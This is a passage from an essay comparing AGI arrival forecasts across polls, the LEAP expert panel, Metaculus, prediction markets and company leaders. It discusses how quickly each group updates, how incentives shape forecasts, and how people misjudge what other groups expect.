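
Polls can also go out of date in a less obvious way, because a forecast of "two years" sounds current whenever someone repeats it. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, for example, repeated the guesses from 2023.

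LEAP offers the only good comparison of how fast the three groups change their minds, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The share of experts who thought AI was most likely to be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the public's average rating of AI's impact hardly changed. If that continues as AI improves, the public's expectations will fall further behind the experts'. Slow updating can explain why the public gives later dates in LEAP, but not why it gives earlier dates in polls that use vague terms.

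### What forecasters gain

Traders can make money by being right, Metaculus forecasters earn points, and LEAP panelists can win prizes. Most people who answer polls gain nothing from accuracy. Rewards may make people think harder about their answers, but their effect on AGI dates is conjecture because no survey here offered them to only some respondents on the same question.

Some incentives have effects that are easier to work out, but these effects vary too much to explain why the groups' dates fall in the order they do. Traders value distant payouts less, so they have less reason to correct long-range prices that are too high or too low. Metaculus offers little reward for updating a forecast on a question that may stay open for decades. LEAP's accuracy prizes went to all three groups, but the groups still disagreed.

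An early forecast can also attract funding for a company or attention to a risk, but it may make a researcher look foolish to colleagues. AI Impacts found a gap of roughly a decade between public statements and surveys. This could be because people say bolder things in public or, more simply, because people with bold views speak up more often. Incentives to exaggerate can't fully explain company leaders' early dates, since Todd found that their recent predictions were mostly only a little too optimistic.

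If bold forecasts get more attention, people's guesses about when others expect AI should be too early. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI with subjective experience, which is different from human-level AI. They asked researchers and the public to guess the year by which each group would see a 50% chance of such AI. Both groups guessed their own median correctly, at 2050, but researchers thought the public would say 2040, and the public thought researchers would say 2035. Participants weren't asked where these impressions came from, so bold forecasts are only a possible explanation.
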